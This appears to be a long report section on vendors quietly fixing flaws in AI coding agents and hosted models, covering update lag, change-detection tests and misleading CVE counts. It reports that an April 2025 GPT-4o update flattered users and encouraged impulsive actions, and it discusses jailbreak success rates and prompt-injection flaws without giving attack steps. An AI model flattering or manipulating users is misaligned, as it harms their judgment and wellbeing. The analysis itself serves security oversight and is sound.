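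Once a hosted repair works for everyone, θ is effectively 1, and an advisory can't help anyone exploit that flaw on that service. Permanent silence then protects users only if the repair is incomplete or the same technique works on other agents. Both are real possibilities with prompt injection, but the vendor can deal with them by leaving the technique out of the advisory and still telling customers which dates and data were affected and what to check.

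## How long users stay on flawed versions

A notice about a fix can speed up installation only among customers who would otherwise have waited. The harm from silence therefore depends partly on how many customers wait, how long they wait, and whether a notice would get them to install the fix sooner.

### Why customers delay updates

Many users delay updates deliberately. CyberScoop reports that developers typically wait a week or more before moving to a new version, because updates often bring performance and stability problems at first. Some IT teams told Yossi Pik that they prefer to run a new version in another environment before installing it. They have more to test with an agent than with most programs, because an update can change the prompts and permission rules along with the rest of the code. After an update, an automated job that used to run unattended may stop to ask for approval.

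Companies in regulated industries sometimes turn updates off entirely and then miss every later fix. Pik finds it ironic that the more cautious customers end up exposed.

Vendors support this caution with slower release channels, such as Claude Code's "stable" channel, which delivers week-old versions. *Release channels*, from OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot), describes an even slower "extended-stable" channel that offers an older monthly release the project still supports. The program can notify these users of updates but never installs them automatically. Even a week's delay matters, since CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) found that attackers had tried 63% of 332 exploited flaws within a week of publication.

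Other delays are accidental, and the user may not know about them:

- An old session can go on running in the background after an update, and Rapoport warns that checking the installed version of Codex can miss it.
- Claude Code's standard Homebrew package follows the stable channel, which adds to the delay of updating by hand.
- On Windows, customers who installed Claude Code through WinGet can turn on automatic upgrades, but Anthropic says these may fail while the program is running.
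- A customer who starts Claude Code through a custom launcher still receives new versions, but the launcher decides which one runs. The repaired program can sit on the disk while the flawed one does the work.
- Teams often run automated jobs from a prepared machine image, which keeps the old version until someone rebuilds it.

To keep up with the releases in Rapoport's review, a Codex user would have had to update by hand about twice a week.

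People who chose to delay updating may change their minds when they learn that a release repairs a serious flaw. People who wrongly believe they are up to date need the number of the first safe version so they can check. Companies also need to know which versions their developers' machines are running, and Pik says that almost no security team can list them.

### Measured delays in other software

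Some of the best current figures come from Censys, a company that scans the public internet and sells security tools. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) describes how Censys followed four widely used server products for two and a half years. One was Cleo, which companies use to transfer files. Before late October 2024, a median of 1.9% of the Cleo servers that reappeared in the scans upgraded each month. After a critical flaw was disclosed, the rate rose to 38.4%. After a second fix and reports of attacks, 63% upgraded by January.

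This is good evidence that customers act when they have a reason to. A silent fix would probably have spread at closer to the earlier rate. But Cleo's customers also heard about real attacks, so an advisory alone might have had a smaller effect.

Censys's figures for n8n are less encouraging. n8n connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive and stores the credentials for those services, so it resembles an agent in the ways that matter here. Censys found 113,926 n8n servers on the public internet and could read the version on 89% of them. Of those, 76% had at least one critical flaw, and the median server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind. All the flaws Censys counted were public by the end of May 2026, so these owners were behind despite disclosure. More than 80 n8n flaws became public in about nine months, and owners may have stopped treating each one as urgent.

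Some systems hardly change. For the four products Censys followed, the share of servers running the oldest versions moved by about one percentage point or less. The SANS Internet Storm Center saw a similar pattern in data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. When the number of machines with a known flaw fell sharply, it was always because organisations had retired old systems, not because they had started patching faster. The Center cautions that Shodan can't always recognise a fix added to an old version, so such scans may overstate the number of flawed machines.

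Servers are an imperfect guide to coding agents, which mostly run on developers' own computers. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015), the classic study of such machines, examined 1,593 flaws in ten desktop programs, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. By the time an exploit for a flaw appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers with the patch was at most 14%. Programs that updated automatically did better. When two programs shared flawed code, the second got its patch a median of 11 days after the first. Anthropic says it took four days to carry the hostname repair from its sandbox library into Claude Code, which is quick by that standard.

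### What scans of OpenClaw can tell us

Data on agents are scarce, and most of the available figures concern copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet. OpenClaw's developers fixed three serious flaws on January 29, 2026. The security company SecurityScorecard then scanned for exposed copies and found that 78% were still running older versions, according to HEAL Security. News of the scan was out by February 9, so those users had been behind for less than two weeks. The figure is also rough, because it depends on identifying older versions by the agent's former names, Clawdbot and Moltbot.

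Estimates of how many copies attackers could take over vary much more. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, while SiliconANGLE (2026) gives 63% for the same research. SiliconANGLE also reports 12,812 vulnerable copies and 28,663 internet addresses, which would be about 45% if each address had one copy. The percentages must be based on counts of different things or at different times, and none of them is safe to quote alone.

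The number of exposed copies is also uncertain. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on January 31, most of which still required an access token. SecurityScorecard's count rose from 24,034 to 40,214 during its investigation. Some of that increase may come from a better method, since the lower number came from searching for page titles and the higher one from matching the site's icon, though Techzine describes it as growth. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 in late March, with more than 15,000 directly exploitable. Yet in Censys' later report, OpenClaw had fewer than half as many exposed servers as n8n, or under 57,000. It seems unlikely that nine in ten copies disappeared in a few months.

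Rapid growth also makes the percentages harder to interpret. A new user normally installs the current version, so the share of old versions can fall even if no existing user updates. To measure update lag properly, researchers would have to follow the same installations over time, as Censys did with Cleo.

The OpenClaw figures also can't show the effect of silent patching, because the project publishes many advisories. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 between January 31 and April 15, an average of more than six a day, so someone who updated once a month could easily have missed a hundred.

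None of these figures covers Claude Code or Codex, which normally run on laptops and in automated jobs, where internet scans can't detect them. The number of people using each version doesn't seem to be public. The vendors could probably work it out, since the agents normally contact the vendors' servers whenever someone uses them.

Outsiders have weaker ways to measure how long users stay on flawed versions. They could look at downloads by version, but an automated job may download the same old version hundreds of times. They could also read public GitHub workflow files, which sometimes pin a tool's version, but this would only show the choices of public projects.

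### An invented example

Without real figures, an invented example can show how a small group of pinned users affects the total. Suppose a vendor silently repairs a flaw in an agent with 10,000 installations. 9,000 of them update with a half-life of seven days, so half of those still on the flawed version move off it each week. The other 1,000 are pinned, and their owners do nothing until someone tells them about the flaw on day 50.

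One machine running the flawed version for one day adds one machine-day of exposure. For N machines with a half-life of h days, the total after T days is:

N × (h ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

By day 50, the updating machines have accumulated 9,000 × 10.1 × 0.993, or about 90,000, machine-days of exposure. The pinned machines add 1,000 × 50, or 50,000, so a tenth of the installations account for more than a third of the exposure. Only about 64 of the updating machines still have the flaw by then, while all 1,000 pinned machines do. If nobody ever told the owners of the pinned machines about the flaw, those machines would overtake the updating ones in total exposure after about three months.

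An advisory on day 0 would help, but how much depends on how people respond. The table gives totals for the first 50 days, rounded to the nearest 5,000.

| What happens | Updating machines | Pinned machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice until day 50 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 140,000 |
| Advisory on day 0; pinned users then update with a half-life of seven days | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Advisory on day 0; pinned users update at Cleo's rate of 38.4% a month | 90,000 | 35,000 | 125,000 |
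| Advisory on day 0; pinned users have a half-life of seven days, and the others speed up from seven days to five | 65,000 | 10,000 | 75,000 |

The last row shows that an advisory can help even people who update automatically, if it persuades them to restart a session they would have left open. These users outnumber the others nine to one, so a small improvement for each has a large total effect.

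The table assumes that every machine-day is equally dangerous, but an advisory could raise the danger by attracting attackers. If users responded as quickly as in the second row, the advisory would still reduce attacks in the first 50 days unless it raised the risk per machine-day by more than about 40%. If they responded at Cleo's slower rate, an increase of about an eighth would cancel the benefit. This is another reason to leave the technical details out of the first notice and to make the notice clear enough that people act on it.

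An advisory on day 0 could not reduce the exposure that came before it. If the flaw had been in the agent for 100 days before the repair, and all 10,000 installations had been running throughout, they would have accumulated a million machine-days of exposure, about seven times the total in the worst row of the table.

### What an update does not repair

An update stops an attacker from using the flaw again, but it can't recover a stolen file or make a stolen password useless. A customer who never learns of the flaw has no reason to check whether files or passwords were stolen. Aonan Guan complained to SecurityWeek about Claude Code's empty-list flaw, saying that teams relying on the sandbox had "no notice afterwards that it had ever been off".

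A customer who learns of a flaw can work out when they were running an affected version and what the agent could reach at the time. They can then check the logs for that period and replace any credentials that the agent might have exposed. Many companies delete logs after a few months, so a notice that arrives a year after the repair may come too late for an investigation, although replacing credentials that still work would help.

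Checking for past compromise is normal advice for other software. The Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet and alerts the owners of vulnerable machines. In *CRITICAL* (2021), it strongly recommends that anyone who receives an alert review the system and network for signs of compromise, because attackers are already exploiting many of the flaws it reports.

Logs may be less helpful with agents. SecurityScorecard points out that an agent's actions can look legitimate even when an attacker is directing them. A company that finds nothing suspicious in its logs therefore can't be certain that nothing happened, and replacing the credentials is often safer.

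A full review after every fix would be impractical when fixes are as frequent as Claude Code's. Customers could reasonably ignore most past exposure and focus on flaws that could have leaked data or credentials without leaving an obvious trace. They can do this only if the vendor tells them which fixes addressed such flaws.

### Automatic updates with and without a notice

Automatic updating is still the best protection against future attacks for most users, because it works for people who never read advisories. If the 9,000 updating machines in the invented example had to be updated by hand, and were updated at the rate Cleo's customers reached after disclosure, they would spend about 310,000 machine-days on the flawed version in the first 50 days instead of 90,000. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a file-transfer server is harder to update than a coding agent,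 but the n8n figures also suggest that vendors can't rely on people to act on notices.

Automatic updates therefore usually protect more people than advisories do, but a vendor rarely has to choose between them. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic published an advisory for a flaw that could let Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. According to the copy held by GitLab (2025), users with automatic updates had already received the fix, and Anthropic had forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update.

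That largely solved the problem of update lag. But the advisory told current users that they were "unaffected", which was true only of the version they were running. Someone who had used an earlier version on untrusted material might already have lost a file. The advisory gave them enough information to realise this, but it would have been more useful if it had suggested checking.

Forced updates override the decisions of companies that pinned a version for good reasons, and may break work that depended on the old behaviour. A vendor can justify this for a serious flaw, but an administrator dealing with the disruption needs to know what the flaw was in order to explain the interruption to staff and decide whether anything that happened before the update needs investigating.

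## Unannounced changes to the model

Pinning Claude Code to one version does not pin the model, which the vendor can change on its own servers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as any change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour without public disclosure. This is much broader than a silent fix, because it includes changes that don't repair a flaw, such as quietly making a model less talkative. Most of the available evidence concerns silent updates in general, so it shows how easily a vendor could repair a model quietly but not how often vendors do so.

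### What can change behind the same name

A dated snapshot, which fixes the weights, protects customers from some changes but not others.

| What changes | What a customer can see | Does a dated snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new model name, if the vendor keeps to its naming rules | Yes |
| The snapshot an alias points to | The current snapshot, if the vendor publishes it | Yes, if the customer uses the full name |
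| System prompt | Sometimes part of the text, otherwise only the behaviour | No |
| Safety classifiers | Warnings, refusals and blocked actions | No |
| Reasoning settings | A menu or notice in the product | No, but customers can often choose the setting |
| Serving software | Odd or worse answers, and sometimes a status notice | No |

Abraham and Bucknall checked what nine model providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclose about changes to their models. All nine put versions or dates in their model names, but only five document a name customers can pin. Only two publish a list of the snapshots each alias currently points to. One alias, "deepseek-chat", went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight providers have a changelog, but only two mark safety-relevant changes in it.

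People who use chatbots know even less. Seven of the providers run one, and none discloses which dated snapshot is behind it.

These scores measure what providers publish, so a provider with a low score may still manage its changes carefully. One person assigned the scores, although a co-author checked the evidence.

Serving software can alter a model even when its weights are public. Many hosts round the weights to fewer digits (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers. Of the seven hosting companies in the study, only Together AI publishes the precision it uses for each model. Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a fingerprint computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that nothing has changed. Abraham and Bucknall take these examples as evidence that other companies could disclose more. A fingerprint would be less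 convincing from a vendor with private weights, since customers would have no files to check it against.

With an installed agent, some of these layers come with the program. Anthropic has changed Claude Code's system prompt through ordinary releases, so a customer may be able to keep the prompt from changing by pinning the program's version, but not by pinning the model alone.

### Changes that vendors later explained

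OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that gave ChatGPT users new GPT-4o weights under the same model name. The company began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It edited the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the problem, then began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

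OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its pre-release tests had generally looked good, though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. A customer who relied on general benchmarks would probably have missed the change too.

Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 were in its serving systems, so users could not have avoided them by choosing a dated snapshot. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, these systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and selected lower-quality responses too often. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16%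 of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) mentions that running the service on three hardware platforms is difficult.

Anthropic posted updates on its public status page and declared the incident resolved on September 17 (*Model output quality*, 2025). It also published a technical account, in which it denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Customers who suspected deliberate cuts could not verify that denial themselves.

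In 2026 Anthropic traced a new round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products, which *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It explained this in a dialog in the product and reversed it on April 7.
- On March 26 it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10, in version 2.1.101.
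- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Broader testing later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic did announce the change to reasoning effort. Customers who called the model directly, without Claude Code or the related products, were unaffected. Each change reached different users at different times, which made the combined effect look like a general decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

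Anthropic's account of these quality problems gave dates, affected models and repaired versions, much of what a security advisory would contain. During the same weeks, the company repaired the hostname flaw in Claude Code's sandbox without sending customers anything comparable. One likely reason is that users complain about bad answers, while few would notice a sandbox flaw.

In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025), of the Codex team, reported that OpenAI's investigation of users' complaints about Codex had found no single large cause, only shifts in behaviour over time and some smaller faults. A developer later traced one regression to a security improvement in the harness. According to johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI shipped the change on October 1, 2025, and the developer reported the cause on January 8, 2026. Tracing it took three months even though the harness's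 code is public.

Customers can't learn everything about a model's changes from its new name either. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how a Codex user found the model inserting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. OpenAI traced the behavior to a training problem that had affected models from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5. Customers could tell from the version numbers that each model was new, but not that it behaved this way.

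None of these accounts describes a vendor quietly repairing a security flaw in a model. The GPT-4o case is the most relevant to safety, since OpenAI said the model's behaviour could affect mental health and lead to risky actions. But the unannounced change was the update that caused the problem, and OpenAI was open about withdrawing it.

### Attempts to detect changes from outside

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure changes that vendors don't explain. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, despite the instruction to return only code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version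 scored 70% while the March version stayed at 52%, so GPT-4 had become better at programming.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the first version of the study in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They argued that it had found changes in behaviour but no evidence of lost ability. The study had counted the formatting marks as failures, and its test of whether the model could recognise primes used only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 usually guessed "prime" and the June version usually guessed "composite".

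Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. However, they drew from all composites in their range, including even numbers, which the March version could easily rule out as primes, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors. The apparent size of GPT-4's decline therefore depended partly on how hard the questions were. Either way, a program that relied on the old behaviour could have stopped working.

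#### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a more general test. The tester collects answers from a service and from a reference copy of the model, then measures how much the two collections differ. For two answers y and y′, let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). If P and Q stand for answers from the reference and the service, the distance is:

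E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2E[k(P, Q)]

E is the average over random pairs of answers to the same prompt. Two answers from one model tend to match in more places than answers from different models, so the distance is close to zero when the models are the same. To check whether the distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and count how often the distance is at least as large as the original.

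In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, the researchers used it to check 31 endpoints, or points of access to a model, for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

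This audit showed that some hosts ran Llama differently, but it did not show that any host had changed it over time. The method can also compare a service with its own earlier answers, which is the only option for closed models such as Claude, but someone must have saved those answers before the change. Passing the test also proves little. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of services that claim to resell access to well-known models, warns that the result applies only to the samples tested. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for such intermediaries.

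#### Watching for any change

Continuous monitoring requires something cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each leading candidate for that token. These numbers vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers average them over many requests. For n candidate tokens, with average log probabilities aᵢ before and bᵢ after, they calculate:

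S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

A large S suggests that the model has changed. The researchers tested this on small models they had altered. Their method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents instead of $146.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and Anthropic was not among the ten providers. They also asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a high threshold to limit false alarms, but without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37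 were false alarms.

In a 2026 study, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their method for detecting model changes doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice. At the lowest temperature, a setting that makes the model pick its top choice, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears. To find these prompts, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep any that produce more than one answer.

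If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, three tries will all match by luck a quarter of the time (2 × 1/2³). The researchers therefore combined the results from five prompts where they could, and in live monitoring counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

Daily tests of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. The test can therefore catch a real substitution, though the host had disclosed this one. Two other changes might be related to another entry in the same changelog.

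The monitored endpoints were mostly cheap, and it is unclear how well the method would work on the models behind leading agents. The researchers searched for tied prompts on a larger set of 131 cheap endpoints and found them on at most 78%. They could not use the method on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

Vendors' contracts can also discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against helping competitors.

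### Whether a change was a repair

An alarm from one of these tests shows that the model's answers changed, but not why. The vendor may have repaired a flaw, added a feature or moved the model to different hardware. The tests can also miss a repair. For instance, a better classifier for malicious web pages would probably not change how the model responds to the letter "x".

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring a repair when they tried a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, with 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4's March snapshot answered 78% of them and its June snapshot answered 31%. OpenAI may have trained the model to resist such attacks. But GPT-4 had also become much more reluctant to answer questions in general. The share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, and that reluctance could partly explain the improvement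 against the jailbreak. GPT-3.5's rate on the jailbreak test fell only from 100% to 96%.

A researcher has to repeat an attack many times before and after a change to find out whether the vendor has repaired the weakness. If a new version cuts the attack's success rate from one in 50 to one in 200, the researcher would need about 860 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The researcher would have to test the old version before the vendor replaced it, when they might have had no reason to do so. Chen and colleagues could make their comparison because OpenAI still offered both snapshots.

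Attackers face similar difficulties, because they have no files to compare when a model is hosted. Even with the weights from before and after an update, they would probably learn much less than they would from a code change, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) typically alters all the weights, so no single altered weight would point to the flaw.

Anyone can still test a hosted model's behaviour, so an attacker could use cheap monitoring to learn that something had changed, but would have to guess what. Someone who already had a working attack would learn of the repair only after the attack stopped working on that version of the model.

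The attack might still work elsewhere. A dated snapshot preserves a model's weaknesses along with its other behaviour, so customers who pin one may miss improvements the vendor makes in newer models. Other companies may also keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service planned to keep it until September 10. Hosted models can therefore have an update lag too. Hosted products are usually excused from prompt notice because customers have nothing to install, but that reason does not apply to customers who must choose a newer snapshot to get the improvement.

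### Announced hardening

Vendors sometimes announce security improvements to a model. In December 2025 OpenAI described its work to harden the agent in its Atlas browser against prompt injection, which included training the model on attacks that its own automated attacker had found. Customers learned that the risk was real and that OpenAI had changed the model in response. They also had reason to stay careful, because such hardening is only partial.

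System cards, the safety reports that vendors publish with new models, can provide more detail. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study publish safety comparisons between versions. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, compares that model's refusal rates and safety results with those of Gemini 3 Pro. A similar figure for prompt injection would help customers decide whether to stop using an older snapshot, and vendors could publish it without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

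An attack success rate is useful only if readers know how many attempts it allows. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same model can therefore look much safer when the rate is reported per attempt than when it is reported per determined attacker.

Readers also need to know which system the vendor tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can select a dated snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall could not determine from the card which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic stated that it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

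An agent's resistance to prompt injection depends on the classifiers, system prompt and tools around the model as well as the model itself, so even an exact snapshot name does not fully identify the system. None of the nine providers gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system they are using matches the one in the safety report. A vendor could repair a classifier the day after publishing an attack rate, and outsiders would not know that the figure was out of date. Such changes also make it harder to track safety over time.

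Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log changes to parts such as system prompts, classifiers and routing within a fixed period. Providers would probably object to the cost, and frequent small changes could make the log hard to use. But an entry could be as short as a date and the name of the changed part. Researchers would then know which tests to repeat, and attackers would learn little more than they could from cheap monitoring.

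## How missing records distort estimates of agent safety

Many customers who can't see what a vendor has changed start with public records when they judge whether its agent is safe. A company choosing between two coding agents may count the CVEs and advisories for each. A researcher following one agent over several years may plot the same counts by month. Both are using published flaws to estimate how safe an agent is, and their estimates can be badly wrong even if every record is accurate, because silently patched flaws may have no record.

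### Counting published flaws

If a vendor fixes F flaws in a year and publishes a share s of them, the number that outsiders can count is:

P = F × s

Suppose two vendors each fix 30 flaws in a year, but one publishes 27 of them and the other publishes 3. Judged by published flaws, the more open vendor looks nine times worse. A customer who chooses the other vendor for its cleaner record gets an agent that may be no safer, and probably won't be told when the next flaw is found.

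The same mistake can occur in comparisons over time. Suppose a vendor fixes 30 flaws every year and publishes 20% of them at first, then 80% under a better policy. Its published count rises from 6 to 24 a year, which a researcher would see as a fourfold increase in flaws even though only the reporting had changed. Becoming a CNA could have this effect, so a rise in Claude Code's CVEs after July 2026 would be weak evidence that the program had become less safe.

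Anyone who knew s could divide by it to recover F, but only the vendor knows s. Outsiders can roughly estimate s by tracking the flaws they reported themselves. *Takedown* (2025) reported 15 security issues to the makers of several coding agents. Two were duplicates, and vendors fixed and assigned CVEs to only 2 of the other 13.

That is not an estimate of s, because the vendors considered some of the issues intended behaviour and declined to fix them. Their security requirements largely excluded attacks that begin with something the user does, such as copying a malicious project. Two vendors with identical software could therefore report different numbers of flaws because they define a flaw differently.

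### A rating built on public evidence

Some buyers use ratings instead of counting flaws themselves. The security company Adversa AI scores 100 agents and encourages companies to compare them. Its *AIRQ Introduction* describes how it scores an agent's "attack surface", or how easily someone could compromise the agent. The company rates ten factors from 0 to 4 based on the agent's design, then adds a penalty to any factor with published evidence of a weakness. A factor with no published research gets no penalty, a moderate CVE adds 1.5, and a serious one adds 2, up to a maximum of 5 for the factor. The attack surface score is the weighted average of the factors, scaled to ten.

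Suppose the agents from the two vendors above have the same design and score 3 on every factor. If the open vendor's 27 CVEs are all serious and cover all ten factors, its agent gets the worst possible score, 10. If the other vendor's 3 CVEs affect one factor each, its agent scores at most 7.6. With no published research, it would score 6. The scores differ much less than the CVE counts, because a second serious CVE on the same factor adds nothing, but the more open vendor still looks worse.

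The rest of the method partly makes up for this. Adversa AI gives the most credit to defences that outsiders can verify, which rewards openness. Its overall score, where higher is better, combines attack surface (A) with the damage a compromised agent could do (B) and the strength of its defences (D):

B × (A × D/7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

A larger attack surface lowers this score when D is below 7 but raises it when D is above 7, because Adversa AI wants to reward capable agents with strong defences. A new CVE can therefore slightly improve the overall rating of a well-defended agent, which is odd if the rating is read as a measure of safety.

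In *The AI risk quadrant for agents*, Adversa AI acknowledges that its scores depend on public research. It reports that 83% of the defences claimed for the agents it covers are not publicly verifiable, and warns that "a clean record today is unexamined, not safe". Buyers who look only at the chart may miss that warning.

### When people search harder

The number of flaws a vendor fixes also depends on how hard people look for them. If an agent contains N flaws, searchers find a share d, and the vendor fixes everything they find, then:

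P = N × d × s

Suppose an agent starts with 200 flaws and its vendor patches every flaw that searchers find. Searchers find 30 in the first year, then get a better tool and find 60 in the second. If the vendor publishes the same share each year, the published count doubles. The agent ends the second year with 110 flaws instead of the 140 it would have had at the old rate of discovery. In this case, the count rises because the agent is becoming safer more quickly.

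Something similar seems to have happened across the software industry in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that an internal model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. The research group Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major vendors and open-source projects. By its count, the June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement. In an update, Epoch AI (2026) put June at around 1,550 and July at around 2,500, about five times that earlier high.

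The software is unlikely to have become five times worse in a few months. Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, and that more people may also have become interested in looking for flaws. The count can't separate these causes or show how many flaws the organisations had found but not yet published.

The number of published CVEs continued to rise. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 17,223 from all CNAs in November 2026, up from 3,009 a year earlier. On July 1, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) described a projection of about 66,000 for the year, 46% above the original forecast. The actual total passed that projection in September. The forecasters argued that more vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean more risk. That is fair for people who install the fixes, but each published flaw can still increase the risk for those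 who don't.

Record-keeping also affects Epoch AI's figures. They count flaws by publication date, so one found in March may appear in June. Organisations also revise old records. After such revisions, the previous monthly high rose from roughly 440 to 490, and June's total fell from more than 3.5 times that high to a little over 3 times. The Linux project became a CVE Numbering Authority in February 2024, and its readiness to assign CVEs since then pushed up the totals for that year and the next.

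These changes do not affect every vendor equally, which makes comparisons between vendors particularly unreliable. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examined the 100 CNAs that publish most and found that only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. The analysis tried to explain why AI discoveries had not yet fully reached the CVE catalogue, so it probably predates the autumn peak. It also mentions Mozilla's report that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in one release. If each had become a separate CVE, a customer comparing browsers by CVE count would have rated Mozilla's lower because Mozilla had searched thoroughly.

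### Why full disclosure would not make counts reliable

Even if every vendor published every fix, customers couldn't rank agents by the number of fixes, because a count gives every flaw the same weight. The Claude Code flaw that let the agent and sandboxed code write outside a user's project had the maximum severity score of 10, while the empty-list flaw had a score of 1.8, yet each adds one to the count.

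A count of flaws also leaves out how long customers were exposed to them. If one vendor repairs 30 flaws within a day of introducing them and another leaves 30 similar flaws for three months, their counts are the same, but the second vendor's customers face far more risk. The number of customers and the range of things an agent can do also matter. An agent that only answers questions about a document has fewer ways to fail than one that runs commands and reads email, so it is likely to have fewer advisories even if its developers are less careful.

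A list of repaired flaws can't show how many remain, so advisories are much better for deciding what to do about a particular flaw than for scoring a vendor.

If advisories are a poor measure of safety anyway, it is reasonable to argue that evaluators should test agents directly instead of worrying about missing records. Testers don't have to rely on what the vendor chose to publish, and they can try the same attacks on two products under similar conditions.

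### How little vendors publish about their tests

Customers who look for safety test results from vendors usually won't find them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on December 31, 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and the index found no information about third-party testing for 23.

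Only four of the agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, customers could at best read about the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn that relying on model documentation may give buyers and regulators false assurance, since an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning.

Their results also show why counting incidents can mislead. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but it was also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Moonshot AI's agent had information in only one field and was not one of those eight agents. A customer who ranked the two by known incidents would prefer the agent with less public safety information. The count itself is uncertain, because the University of Cambridge's press statement,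 *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives five agents with incidents instead of eight.

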